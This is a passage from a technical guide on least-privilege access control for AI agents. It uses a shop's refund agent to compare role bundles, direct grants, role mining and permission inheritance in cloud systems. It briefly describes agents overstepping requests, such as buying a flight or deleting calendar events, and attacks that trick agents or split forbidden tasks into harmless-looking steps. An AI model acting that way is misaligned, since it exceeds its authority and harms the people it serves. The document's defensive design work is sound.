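Suppose a customer tells the shop that it charged her twice. The refund agent could read the ticket, read her order and its payments, issue the refund and reply. That plan needs four of the agent's five permissions, so it meets the condition. The agent could instead export the whole payment ledger and search it for duplicate charges, but that plan fails because the grant doesn't include exporting the ledger. MiniScope, given only the ledger plan, would find the narrowest scope that allows the export and request approval for it. The person approving it wouldn't learn that reading one order would have been enough.

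The result depends on which permissions the agent has been granted. If it has all seven permissions from its two roles, both plans meet the condition, and Zhou and Zhang would compare them by how much access and disclosure each requires, its cost, and the effort it demands of users. Before anyone has granted anything, G is empty and every useful plan fails, so whoever writes the first list has to compare the plans directly. The shop gets its five permissions by choosing the less intrusive plan for each kind of ticket and combining the permissions those plans need. The permission to reverse a refund is included because some tickets are about refunds issued by mistake.

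The quality threshold can also rule out the less intrusive plan. If an order record shows only one payment even when the customer paid twice, reading it won't reveal the error. When no adequate plan fits the grant, Zhou and Zhang suggest proposing a limited extension, accepting a reduced result or asking for clarification. The shop might let the agent search one customer's payments, or have it pass these tickets to a clerk. Some plans can't be ranked against each other, such as one that reads sensitive local files and one that discloses data to an outside company.

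An agent may also need to explore before it can tell which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising this exploration separately, with limited access, and treating any further access as a new request. Agents have little reason to limit the privileges they use unless prompted. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), systems enforce privilege when an agent acts but don't represent it as a factor during planning.

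### Learning permissions from trial runs

A trial run shows which data an application uses. *OAuthHub* (2026) describes trial runs of 11 randomly selected applications that connect to Google accounts. The researchers created test accounts, granted the permissions each application requested, worked through its main features and recorded which data it accessed. The teaching platform Canvas, for example, requested full access to Google Drive but only read files, so that students could select one to submit. The researchers checked their method by reading the source code of three of the applications. Reading an agent's source code would be less helpful, because the model chooses the steps at run time.

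A trial won't reveal a permission that none of its tasks require. If one ticket in 500 requires the agent to reverse a refund, a trial with 200 randomly chosen tickets has a (499/500)<sup>200</sup>, or 67%, chance of containing none. The shop would need about 1,500 tickets for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Writing a test ticket for each rare case would take less work, but someone would have to think of the cases, which means going back to the job description.

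Trials can also lead the shop to grant permissions that the task doesn't need. If the agent exports the ledger once during a trial, the log shows the export permission in use, even though reading the order would have worked. Zhou and Zhang describe SkillScope, a system that replays tasks to assess whether an action exceeds what the task needs. The shop could remove the export permission, rerun the same tickets and check whether the agent still gets them right. Later, it can use similar logs to trim a live agent's permissions.

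### Defining permissions over resources

A log of tool names isn't enough to work out which permissions a task needs, because the same call can be harmless or serious depending on its arguments. An agent may use the same "read order" tool to read order 5512 or every order in the shop. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) therefore defines permissions over resources instead of tool calls. Each permission pairs a set of resources with an action, such as read, write or create.

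The application arranges its resources in a hierarchy. In a calendar, a year contains months and a month contains days, so permission to read October 2026 includes October 15. When the agent makes a call, the application works out which resources the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the ones the agent has permission to use and blocks the call if any remain. If the agent has permission to read only October 15 but asks for October 15 and 16, the 16th remains, so the call fails. AC4A repeats the check for each action, so permission to read a day never allows the agent to change it. The same permission applies whether the agent calls the calendar's programming interface or clicks through its web page.

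One of the paper's two case studies is a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Sharma and Grossman warn that an agent asked to find a good flight might buy one, and that an agent asked to find room in a calendar might delete events to make room. With permissions over resources, the traveller could let the agent read the calendar for the week of the trip and create new events, but not change or delete existing ones. Buying the ticket could require a separate permission.

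AC4A enforces a list of permissions but doesn't determine what should be on it. It also relies on each application to correctly identify which resources a call touches. Even when the application does so, some information can leak. An agent that may read only this week's events can learn about next week's from an entry marked "weekly". Detailed permissions also mean more decisions for the user. Zhu and colleagues considered limiting a Slack permission to a single recipient, but left such limits as an optional extension because people facing too many detailed prompts may approve them without reading. In the shop, software could avoid those prompts by generating the entry for order 5512 when the ticket arrives.

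### Can models write the list themselves?

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tests whether a model can work out the permissions for a task before starting it. The model receives an instruction and a description of a computer environment, and must list the files an agent should be able to read, write or execute. The paper's benchmark, AuthBench, contains 120 realistic tasks. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Automated tests checked whether an agent restricted to the model's list could finish the task, and whether an attack on that agent would succeed.

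Leading models often wrote lists that left out permissions the task required and also included unused or sensitive ones, so making a model stricter or more generous overall wouldn't solve the problem. Giving models more time to reason didn't solve it either. Each model made its own kind of error more consistently. One kept writing broad lists that exposed sensitive files, and another kept writing lists too narrow to complete the task.

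The researchers concluded that a model struggles to find everything a task needs and reject everything it doesn't in a single pass, so they split the work in two. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might need. It then checks whether the task requires each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested. A person could write the refund agent's list in the same two passes, adding the ledger export in the first as a way to investigate double charges and removing it in the second because reading the order is enough.

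Choosing from a list of options is easier than writing one. Xu gave six frontier models a choice between minimal and larger sets of permissions, and they picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Xu also scored the options on four measures of risk: the number of operations, how many of them change data, the number of services reached and the amount of administrative power. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was no riskier than the model's choice on any of the four measures.

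## Choosing between role bundles and direct grants

Once the shop knows what an agent needs, an administrator has to enter those permissions in the access-control system. The refund agent alone needs five direct grants. Roles are more appealing when there are many agents, because several agents can share one role, but they rarely need exactly the same permissions.

### A count for forty agents

Suppose the shop grows to 40 agents, each needing eight permissions. A simple measure of the administrator's work is the number of records to create and keep correct. Each record grants a permission to an agent, assigns a role to an agent, or places a permission in a role. The table covers the case where each agent with a role has only one, and that role includes all eight permissions the agent needs.

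| Arrangement | Records | Permissions the agents receive | Excess permissions | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four roles of 12 permissions | 40 + 48 = 88 | 480 | 160 | 33% |
| Eight roles of 10 permissions | 40 + 80 = 120 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Direct grants | 40 × 8 = 320 | 320 | 0 | 0% |
| One exact role per agent | 40 + 320 = 360 | 320 | 0 | 0% |

The four broad roles take 88 records instead of 320, but they give each agent four permissions it doesn't need. Doubling the number of roles halves the excess and adds only 32 records. Giving every agent its own exact role takes the most records, 360, because the administrator still has to list all 320 permissions and then add 40 records, one to connect each agent to its role.

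In general, if n agents each need k permissions and there are r roles of m permissions, then

records = n + r·m

excess permissions = n(m − k)

With exact roles, m equals k and there is no excess. Exact roles take fewer records than direct grants when r < n(k − 1)/k, which for the shop means fewer than 35 roles. If the 40 agents formed 20 pairs with identical needs, 20 exact roles would take 200 records and leave no excess. Any waste comes from putting agents with different needs in the same role.

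The count also weights all excess permissions equally. The shop may accept the extra four to save 232 records if they let an agent read shipping rates, but it shouldn't if one of them lets the agent export the payment ledger.

### Changes, mistakes, reviews and removals

The administrator also has to maintain the records. Suppose each of the four broad roles has ten agents, and the payment company introduces a new lookup that all ten agents in one role need. Adding it to the role takes one record, whereas direct grants would take ten. If only one agent needs the lookup, either method takes one record, but adding it to the role gives the other nine agents a permission they don't need, which is one way roles become too broad over time.

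Roles also keep agents with the same job from ending up with different permissions. If an administrator gets 1% of records wrong, updating ten agents through direct grants has a 9.6% chance of leaving at least one with the wrong access. Editing their shared role has only a 1% chance of error, but an error affects all ten agents. Both methods average one wrong grant for every ten of these ten-agent updates. If a role edit omits a permission the agents need, all ten will fail and someone will notice quickly. An unnecessary permission causes no failures, so all ten may keep it for a long time.

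With the four roles, reviewing all 40 agents means checking 48 role entries and 40 assignments instead of 320 separate grants. The reviewer needs to see what each role contains, but the base RBAC standard doesn't require products to show this. Without that list, a reviewer could approve the "Payments" role for a refund agent without noticing that it includes the ledger export. For a single agent, a direct list of eight permissions is easier to review.

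An administrator can remove an agent's role with one deletion, but removing its direct grants takes eight. Disabling the agent's account stops it in one step under either system. Withdrawing a dangerous permission from every agent takes at most four role edits, or up to 40 deletions of direct grants. But withdrawing it from only one agent is easier with direct grants. With roles, the administrator would have to withdraw the permission from all ten agents that share the role, move the one agent to another role, or block the permission with a separate limit.

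Deleting a record may not stop the agent immediately. If the agent issues one refund a second and its token stays valid for another 15 minutes, it can issue 900 more. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes Parakhin's proposal to count an agent's operations instead of minutes, which caps the number of unauthorised operations after a revocation at the same level however fast the agent works. The delay affects roles and direct grants equally, so an administrator who needs fast revocation should consider how services check access as well as how many records to delete.

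### What companies saved with human users

The administrative savings from roles are better documented for employees than for agents. *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010), a NIST-commissioned study, surveyed companies that together employed about 2 million people. It estimated that roles saved $142.92 per employee per year, in 2009 dollars, compared with older methods such as access lists, which assign permissions directly to users.

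Most of this saving, $110.74 or 77%, came from easier maintenance and certification of the access policy, which includes showing auditors who can do what. Another $29.80 came from employees spending less time waiting for access, and only $2.38 came from administrators spending less time setting up accounts. One company said it adopted roles because the managers who approved access understood job names but not the technical names of permissions.

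Setting up roles cost an average of $241.01 per employee and took about 18 months. Most of that paid staff to design roles and match them to people and permissions. A company would need about 20 months of full savings, minus $1.47 a year in maintenance fees, to recover the cost. The figures are survey estimates, and NIST had helped develop the technology under study. But 84% of the companies using roles said roles had made their access policy more efficient to maintain.

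The savings would be different for agents. The $29.80 is wages paid to people who can't yet do their jobs, and an agent draws no wage while it waits for a permission. The savings on maintenance and certification are more likely to carry over, because people still have to review what agents can do. But those savings depend on many principals fitting a few well-defined jobs, and O'Connor and Loomis concluded that some users and permissions would always cost too much to fit into roles.

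Companies also varied their approach by system. Roles were the main method for 56% of human-resources systems but only 20% of web services, where 51% used access lists. An agent's tools often connect to web services, so companies may find roles less convenient for agents than for staff. Many companies combined roles with access lists, using one as the main method and the other as a supplement.

### Role explosion

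*Role explosion* happens when administrators keep adding roles to fit exceptions, sometimes until there are almost as many roles as principals. Suppose the shop's agents do four jobs, in five countries, with three different refund limits. If every combination has its own role, the shop has 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 roles for 40 agents. Administrators often create a role by copying an old one and changing an entry, so anyone who later finds a mistake in the original has to find all the copies.

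Some organisations' permissions leave little room for shared roles. Ene, Horne and colleagues (2008) calculated the smallest number of roles that could reproduce the permissions in nine real data sets in *Fast Exact and Heuristic Methods for Role Minimization Problems*. One data set had 35 users and needed 34 roles. Its solution took 7,246 records, slightly more than the 7,220 direct grants it would replace. Another had 10,021 users and 277 permissions, and needed 276 roles.

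Ene and colleagues warned that in such cases roles only add a layer of complexity. The large number of roles may reflect real differences between jobs, but it may also come from years of mistakes in the permission records. In their largest data set, about four-fifths of the roles had only one user, and they suggested that administrators could use these single-user roles to help find incorrect grants.

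Before creating roles, the shop should therefore count the different sets of permissions its agents need, not the agents themselves. Forty copies of the refund agent can share one role that grants exactly what they need. But if different teams built 40 agents for different purposes, each may need its own set, and direct grants would then take fewer records than roles.

### Role mining

An organisation with many existing grants can use *role mining*, which is the computation of roles from those grants. The starting point is a table, UPA, with a row for each user and a column for each permission. A cell contains 1 if the user has the permission and 0 otherwise. The basic problem is to find the smallest set of roles that reproduces the table exactly. In the notation of the core model, where UA lists each user's roles and PA lists each role's permissions, this means that

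UPA(u, p) = 1 if and only if there is a role r such that (u, r) ∈ UA and (r, p) ∈ PA.

The problem is hard because a role can contain any combination of permissions, and the best choice for one role depends on the others. Forty permissions allow more than a trillion combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with its size, and most experts doubt that one exists. Even guaranteeing an answer reasonably close to the minimum is hard.

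Finding the fewest roles that cover a real permission table can be much easier than the worst case. Ene and colleagues found the exact minimum for all nine of their data sets by setting aside grants that could not affect the answer. If any role that includes grant g could also include grant d, the program can remove d, solve the smaller problem, and then add d back to whichever role contains g, without creating another role. This reduced their largest data set from 185,294 grants to 97, and the whole calculation took 29 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time.

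Using the fewest roles doesn't always minimize the number of records needed to connect roles to users and permissions. For that data set, the minimum was 398 roles, which needed 87,053 records. A different set of 928 roles needed only 21,987, which is 12% of the number of original direct grants. An administrator who uses a program to find the fewest roles may therefore get a set that is harder to maintain.

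The roles also have to make sense to people. Ene and colleagues reported that "customers are unwilling to deploy roles that they can't understand", and called this the biggest barrier they had met when using mined roles. A program might put reading orders and changing prices in one role because the same eight employees happen to have both permissions, but a manager wouldn't know what to call the role or who should receive it next. The researchers recommended combining role mining with roles designed from people's jobs.

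### Accepting an imperfect match

A perfect match can also preserve old mistakes. *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise*, by Vaidya, Atluri and colleagues, gives an example with four users and five permissions. The middle column below shows the permissions the users should have. The right-hand column shows their permissions after someone has granted three unnecessary ones and removed a necessary one.

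| User | Correct permissions | Permissions in the faulty table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Two roles can reproduce the correct permissions. One has permissions 1, 2 and 3, the other has 3 and 5, and User 3 gets both. Reproducing the faulty table exactly takes three roles. One of them contains permissions 1 and 4, so anyone who later receives that role will get permission 4, which nobody should have.

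One solution is to find the smallest set of roles that produces no more than δ differences from the original table. Another is to fix the number of roles and minimise the differences. Vaidya and colleagues tested a program that uses the first method. It finds the permissions that each pair of users has in common and treats each set of shared permissions as a possible role. It then repeatedly picks the role that accounts for the most remaining grants, until the differences are within the limit.

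When the researchers added random errors to real data, this method worked better than exact matching. It worked best when δ equalled the amount of error, which an administrator usually won't know in advance. The program never gives a user a permission that is missing from the original table, so it can leave out permissions granted by mistake but can't restore ones removed by mistake.

The definition of δ weights an extra permission and a missing one equally. In *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining*, Crampton, Eiben and colleagues (2024) argue that these are different problems, because an extra permission may threaten security while a missing one may stop someone from working. Their method lets an administrator forbid either kind of change, or a change to a particular cell of the table. For example, the shop could accept roles that give some agents unnecessary access to shipping rates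 but reject any solution that gives another agent the ledger export.

Tolerating excess permissions lets an organisation use fewer roles. In the shop's count, accepting 160 excess permissions reduces the number of records to 88. Crampton and colleagues propose calculating a range of solutions, each with the fewest possible differences for its number of roles, so the organisation can choose between them. Their exact approach was impractical for the largest data sets that Ene and colleagues had used, but it worked in many cases when the number of either roles or differences was small.

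For agents, it is usually better to define roles that leave out some needed permissions and to add those with direct grants. Suppose each agent needs eight permissions and shares six of them with the other nine agents in its group. The shop could make four roles, each with one group's six shared permissions, and grant each agent its other two directly. This takes 40 assignments, 24 role entries and 80 direct grants, or 144 records, and leaves no excess permissions. That is less than half the number of records needed with direct grants alone, and 24 more than with the eight roles, which left 80 excess permissions.

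The shop should run this calculation on the lists of what its agents need, not what they already have. If most of its agents already have unnecessary access to the ledger, a role-mining program will include that access in their role.

### The dispute over roles for agents

Even a role that grants only the permissions an agent needs will allow both a deserved refund and one that a stranger has tricked the agent into making. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call when it happens, instead of relying on broad trust granted in advance.

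Tallam argues that roles are also inadequate when several agents work together, even if prompt injection is solved. Suppose one agent reads a list of customers who bought a medical device, another reads delivery addresses, and a third combines the two for an employee. Each agent may have permission to read its data, but the employee may not be allowed to know which households have the device. Tallam adds that permissions can change while the agents are working, so a result may rely on access that has since been withdrawn.

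Deciding on each call separately doesn't fully solve this either. Tallam cites an attack that splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps and succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit the combined effect of several actions as one of the main unsolved problems. These findings count against relying on roles alone, but they also mean that replacing roles with per-call checks would leave a serious gap.

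The case for keeping roles is that they set an outer limit people can review before the agent starts. If the refund agent's role doesn't include exporting the ledger, a reviewer can rule out that action without considering every possible ticket. The limit also helps when a more detailed rule fails. If a faulty rule approves every request that mentions a valid order number, the agent may issue bad refunds, but its role still prevents it from changing payout accounts.

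Both sides want the system to check individual actions. They mostly disagree about whether it is also worth maintaining a role that sets the outer limit on what an agent may do. It probably is for a large group of similar agents, because the role keeps that limit short enough to review. For a single agent, a list of direct grants provides the same protection. The argument for having an outer limit is therefore stronger than the argument for using a role to set it.

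### Rules based on attributes and relationships

Attribute-based access control allows or denies an action based on facts about the principal, the resource, the action and the circumstances. The shop could write a rule that allows a refund if the agent belongs to the support team, the order is from the agent's country and the amount is no more than the agent's refund limit. That one rule can replace the 60 roles for different jobs, countries and limits. But an agent's effective permissions then depend on data that may change at any minute, so a reviewer can't simply read them from a list. The facts also have to come from reliable systems. If the rule takes the order's price from the agent's own message, a misled agent can supply a false price and pass the check.

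Relationship-based access control grants access based on how the principal is connected to the resource. Tallam traces it to Zanzibar, a Google system that stores permissions as a network of relationships, such as ownership and group membership. In the shop, the system might let the refund agent read order 5512 because the agent is handling a ticket opened by the customer who placed that order. When the agent closes the ticket, the connection and the access end. This limits the agent to the orders relevant to its current task, which a role can't easily do. But someone has to keep the relationships up to date, because the agent keeps its access if a ticket is left open by mistake. Tallam adds that Zanzibar was designed for people and fairly stable resources, so it doesn't by itself determine what happens when one agent delegates to another or combines other agents' results.

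### Roles that cover several tools

A system at Microsoft uses roles as an outer limit on what agents can do and adds conditions to individual calls. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system controls more than 20 agents that help run network equipment in a cloud provider's data centres.

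Each tool's team writes the tool's access policy in a file and defines basic roles, such as one for reading the network layout. Teams that want to use the agents can then combine permissions from several tools in their own role. In one example, a role for network operations includes the basic reading role for the layout tool, one extra function from that tool, and viewing roles for two other tools. It also includes a pattern that limits the layout tool to three data centres, whose names begin with "dc1", "dc2" or "dc3".

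The system checks each call in stages, and the call must pass all of them. The principal must belong to an approved group and have access to both the tool and the particular function it is calling. The system then compares the call's arguments with the permitted patterns and checks circumstances such as whether there is an active incident. The agent also acts for a named person and can't exceed that person's permissions.

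Most denials came at the stage that checks arguments. Those calls had already passed the tool and function checks, so a role that listed only functions would have allowed them. This is direct evidence for adding conditions to roles, although it doesn't show how many of the calls would have caused harm. In an example from Malik and colleagues, an agent that may look up devices could list every device in the network if its arguments weren't limited.

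A pattern that blocks changes to any environment whose name begins with "prod-" won't protect a production system that someone has named differently. A pattern that lists the permitted names is safer, because it also blocks changes to environments with names nobody anticipated. Neither kind can express every useful condition. For example, matching the text of a refund request can't establish whether the amount exceeds the price of the order.

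Because teams manage their own policies, they can change them quickly. Another person has to approve each edit, and the system starts enforcing it within 30 seconds of the team merging it. The median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8 after teams took over from a central group, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this approach depends on each team knowing enough about security to write a good policy. The central group therefore sets some limits that the teams can't override.

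They also report no unauthorised changes by agents in eight months, and say the system blocked all 47 attempts to gain extra privileges that it detected. These are the designers' own figures, and they aren't entirely consistent. The paper's summary mentions thousands of operations a day, while its results list 450 by agents. The system also bars agents from changing the core platform or network devices. An agent that finds a problem there must hand the repair to a fixed program that engineers wrote and tested in advance. The absence of unauthorised changes therefore provides little evidence about how well the roles would control agents that could change those systems themselves.

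The shop could use the same structure for a group of refund agents. One role spanning the ticket and order systems would let the agents read and reply to tickets and read orders, with a rule limiting them to orders connected to their current tickets. The shop could grant the refund permission directly to the agents that issue refunds, and have the payment system compare each amount with the price paid. A fixed program could reverse mistaken refunds, so no agent would need permission to reverse them.

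### Matching the method to the case

The choice depends on how many agents share the same needs, how long the work lasts, and how much damage a permission could do.

| Case | What to grant | Why | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar agents | A role with the permissions they all need, plus direct grants for the differences | One edit updates every agent, and the exceptions stay out of the role | Someone adding a permission to the role for the sake of one agent |
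| One unusual agent | Direct grants | A role with one member takes an extra record and is no easier to review | Grants that remain after the agent's job changes |
| A short task | Direct grants that expire and cover only the resources the task concerns | A role would usually include permissions for other tasks | Tokens that still work after the task has ended |
| A high-risk permission | A direct grant to the few agents that need it, with conditions on every call, or a fixed program that acts for them | Other agents won't receive it as part of a role | Conditions that rely on information from the agent itself |

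## Calculating what an agent inherits

The role or direct grants an administrator chooses for an agent give it only some of its permissions. The role may contain another role, the agent's account may belong to a group, and someone may have granted access to a whole company folder that includes the shop's orders. To find the agent's effective permissions, the administrator has to check each of these sources and combine the permissions they give.

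### Counting the refund agent's permissions

Suppose the shop gives the refund agent the Support role instead of the Ticket Desk and Payments roles. Support has ten permissions, including the five the agent needs. It also inherits every permission in Basic Staff, a role the shop designed for new employees. The shop's account system also puts every new account in a group called Everyone, which has its own permissions.

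| Route | Permissions | Number | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Read tickets, reply to tickets, read orders, issue refunds, reverse refunds, merge tickets, cancel orders, change delivery addresses, create discount codes, read customers' phone numbers | 10 | 5 |
| Basic Staff, through Support | Read the staff directory, read shared calendars, book meeting rooms, send internal messages, submit expense claims | 5 | 0 |
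| Everyone group | Search the shared drive, upload files to it, share its files with outsiders | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | 5 |

The agent has 18 effective permissions, of which 13 are excess, an excess share of 13/18, or 72%. If an administrator trimmed the agent's own role, Support, to exactly the five permissions the agent needs, the agent would still have 13 permissions, more than twice as many as it needs. Eight of those would be excess, a share of 62%.

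In general, the effective permissions of agent a are

E(a) = (D(a) ∪ R(a) ∪ G(a) ∪ T(a)) \ N(a)

D(a) contains the agent's direct grants. R(a) contains the permissions from its roles and any roles they inherit from, G(a) those from its groups, and T(a) those from the template that created it. N(a) contains the permissions that a denial cancels, and the backslash means "except". For the refund agent, R has 15 permissions, G has three and the other sets are empty. A permission cap would reduce the result.

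If the Everyone group also granted permission to read the staff directory, the agent would still have 18 permissions, but it would keep that one even if the administrator removed it from Basic Staff. The administrator should therefore record every source of each permission.

### Role hierarchies

A role hierarchy is a set of links through which some roles inherit from others. The notation r ⪰ s means that role r is senior to role s and inherits from it. In the RBAC standard, this relation is a *partial order*. Every role counts as senior to itself, two different roles can't each be senior to the other, and the links carry through, so if r ⪰ s and s ⪰ t, then r ⪰ t. Using the assignment relations PA and UA from the core model, a role's permissions and members are

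permissions(r) = { p : (p, s) ∈ PA for some role s with r ⪰ s }

members(r) = { u : (u, s) ∈ UA for some role s with s ⪰ r }

A senior role inherits the permissions of the roles junior to it, and its members also count as members of those junior roles. Support is senior to Basic Staff, so it gets Basic Staff's permissions, and the refund agent, as a member of Support, also counts as a member of Basic Staff.

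The direction of inheritance is easy to get wrong. In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role-Based Access Control*, Li, Byun and Bertino found that the standard's formula for permissions was backwards. Read literally, it would give Basic Staff all the permissions of Support, so every new employee could issue refunds.

A role can inherit directly from any number of others in a *general* hierarchy, but from only one in a *limited* hierarchy. For example, a limited hierarchy lets Support and Warehouse both inherit from Basic Staff, but it doesn't let a Returns role combine the permissions of Support and Warehouse by inheriting from both. A limited hierarchy is easier to audit because an auditor can trace any role's permissions down a single chain.

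Removing a link can cause trouble in either form. Suppose Senior Support inherits from Support, and the shop makes Support inherit from Warehouse for the Christmas rush. Senior Support then gets the Warehouse permissions too. When the shop deletes the temporary link in January, the standard lets the product either keep or break the indirect link between Senior Support and Warehouse. Keeping it leaves Senior Support with Warehouse permissions that nobody meant it to keep. Breaking it also deletes any link from Senior Support to Warehouse that the shop had created on purpose before the rush.

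Li, Byun and Bertino traced this problem to systems that store only the finished ordering, without recording which links an administrator added and which the system derived. They proposed storing the added links and recalculating the rest after each change. An auditor should ask for the added links too, because two different sets can produce the same ordering today but different permissions after the next deletion.

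### What "inherits" can mean

"Support inherits from Basic Staff" can mean three things, which Li, Byun and Bertino call permission, user and activation inheritance. These three kinds of inheritance produce different results when the refund agent starts a session and activates Support.

| Meaning, if it is the only one in force | After the agent activates Support | Can the agent activate Basic Staff alone? |
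|---|---|---|
| Support gains the permissions of Basic Staff | It has 15 role permissions, with one role active | No |
| Basic Staff gains the members of Support | It has 10 role permissions, and must activate Basic Staff to get the other five | Yes |
| Activating Support also activates Basic Staff | It has 15 role permissions, with both roles active | No |

The agent has the three permissions from Everyone in every case. In a system without sessions, the first two meanings give the same result, and the third doesn't apply because there is nothing to activate.

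Permission inheritance lets people use a senior role without knowing which junior roles it draws on. That convenience matters less for an agent, since the software around it can keep track of the roles. User inheritance is better for least privilege, because a user can activate only the junior role when that is enough.

The standard allowed all three meanings of "inherits" without clearly choosing one, so an administrator can't tell from the word whether activating a role will give an agent 10 permissions or 15. Li, Byun and Bertino suggested always using permission and user inheritance together, and adding activation inheritance wherever a session can have several active roles. They considered Sandhu's earlier proposal of separate hierarchies for permissions and activation more flexible but more complicated.

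### Groups inside groups and grants from above

A group can belong to another group. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, an agent receives the roles assigned to every group it belongs to, directly or through other groups, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* If the refund agent belongs to a Refund Agents group, and that group belongs to Customer Service, the agent receives every role assigned to Customer Service. Someone who checks only the agent's direct memberships will miss those roles. The token the agent presents to Azure lists both its direct and indirect memberships.

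Microsoft doesn't let agents join role-assignable groups, the groups that can receive Entra's administrative roles, but agents can still gain access through other groups. Microsoft also doesn't let a company assign its own custom Entra roles to agents, so an administrator who can't find a narrow built-in role has to use a broader one or rely on individual permissions.

Cloud services also arrange resources in a hierarchy. In Google Cloud, an organisation contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain resources such as databases and virtual machines. An allow policy lists who has which roles. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* defines the effective allow policy for a resource as the union of its own policy and the one it inherits from its parent. A role granted on a folder therefore applies in every project inside it.

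A narrower grant at a lower level doesn't reduce a broader one from above. If an employee has the Editor role on a project, giving them the Viewer role on one resource in it has no effect, because Editor already includes everything in Viewer. Azure has four levels (management group, subscription, resource group and resource) and combines assignments the same way. A user with the Contributor role on a subscription and the Reader role on one of its resource groups is still a Contributor in that group.

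"Read files" counts as one permission whether the shop grants it on the Refunds project or on a folder of 12 projects, including Payroll. The folder grant will also cover any project the shop later adds to that folder. An auditor should therefore record the level of each grant, such as project or folder, beside the permission.

People who manage a single Google Cloud project may not be able to see every policy it inherits, because that requires permission to view the policies of the parent folders and organisation. Someone with that access can use a command that lists every allow and deny policy affecting the project, or a tool called Policy Troubleshooter. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot policies*, the tool takes a principal, a resource and a permission, determines whether the principal can use the permission, and lists the policies responsible. It can show whether the refund agent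 can read a payroll file, for example, but only if someone checks for that specific access.

### Cancelling an inherited permission

Some systems let an administrator grant a permission at a high level and cancel it lower down. Google Cloud's *Deny policies* describes an engineering group that is allowed to manage service account keys throughout a folder. A deny policy on the folder's production project stops the group from creating or deleting keys there. Google Cloud checks deny policies before allow policies, so the denial takes effect whatever roles the engineers have. An administrator can exempt particular people or groups from a denial. If the system can't evaluate a denial's condition, the denial applies.

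Only some permissions can appear in a deny policy, so an administrator has to check Google's list before relying on one. A denial on one project also leaves the broad grant in force everywhere else, so if the company adds a second production project to the folder, the engineers will inherit access to that project too. Granting them access to each suitable project separately takes more work but avoids this mistake.

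Azure also checks for denials first. But Tutorials Dojo, a training site, says that Azure's own services create and manage most of them, so they aren't an everyday tool for administrators. Journey of the Geek's *Azure Authorization* explains that the NotActions field in an Azure role definition only subtracts actions from that role. It isn't a denial, so a user still has the action if another role grants it.

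Suppose one role allows every payment action except exporting the ledger, and another role includes the export. If A₁ and A₂ are the actions the two roles list, and N₁ is the exception in the first role, an agent with both roles has

(A₁ \ N₁) ∪ A₂

which includes the export. A true denial of N₁ would apply after the union, (A₁ ∪ A₂) \ N₁, and would remove it.

Kubernetes is a system for running software across a cluster of computers. Its *Using RBAC Authorization* documentation describes role-based permissions as purely additive, so a role can grant access but not deny it. A Role applies in one namespace, a named section of the cluster. An administrator can grant a ClusterRole within individual namespaces or across the whole cluster. DocsOps, a third-party guide, adds that some ClusterRoles automatically inherit the rules of others. To take a permission away from an agent, an administrator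 has to find every role that grants it and edit each one or remove the agent's assignment to it.

A wildcard stands for every item of some kind, including items that don't exist yet. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that a wildcard grant gives access to types of object created later. Google Cloud's wildcard denials also cover future permissions, but in a denial this is the safer behaviour.

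| System | Routes to trace | How to stop an inherited permission |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Groups, organisation, folders, project, resource | Remove the grant, or deny the permission if Google allows it |
| Azure | Nested groups, management group, subscription, resource group, resource | Remove the grant; denials exist, but Azure services create most of them |
| Kubernetes | Grants in the namespace and across the cluster, and roles that inherit from other roles | Remove the grant or edit the role; there are no denials |
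| Entra agent blueprints | Blueprint grants and the agent's own grants | Remove the blueprint grant, or switch off inheritance for the service; Microsoft blocks some permissions for all agents |

### Templates that create many agents

An administrator can use an Entra blueprint to avoid approving the same permissions for every copy of an agent. The administrator grants a permission to the *blueprint principal*, the object that represents the blueprint inside one company's Entra system. If the blueprint's developer has marked the relevant service as inheritable, all the company's existing and future agents created from the blueprint receive the permission.

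In Entra, an agent inherits a permission for a service only if the service is marked as inheritable and the permission is granted to the blueprint principal. When Entra issues a token to an agent, it merges the inherited permissions with any granted to that agent directly.

The choice of what to inherit is coarse. According to Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints*, the developer can choose "all allowed" or "none" for each service, separately for delegated and application permissions. "All allowed" includes permissions that an administrator later grants to the blueprint principal. As with a shared role, an administrator should therefore grant a permission directly to an agent if only that agent needs it.

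Another Microsoft page describes a more granular option, in which the developer lists up to 40 individual permissions for each service. The two pages also give different limits on how many services a blueprint can cover (60 and 10). An administrator should therefore test what an agent actually inherits before relying on the more granular option.

Microsoft states that inherited permissions don't appear as permissions on the agent in the Entra admin centre or through Microsoft Graph, and appear only in the agent's token. An auditor who opens the refund agent's page could therefore wrongly conclude that it has no permissions. Compass Security lists four places where the relevant settings or grants may be: the blueprint's declared needs, its inheritance settings, the blueprint principal and the agent itself. Microsoft provides a command that checks whether agents will inherit the blueprint's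 permissions.

When administrators approve a blueprint, they see any permissions it declares that its agents need. That list may be incomplete, because an application can request an undeclared permission later. If an administrator consents and the service is inheritable, all the blueprint's agents receive that permission.

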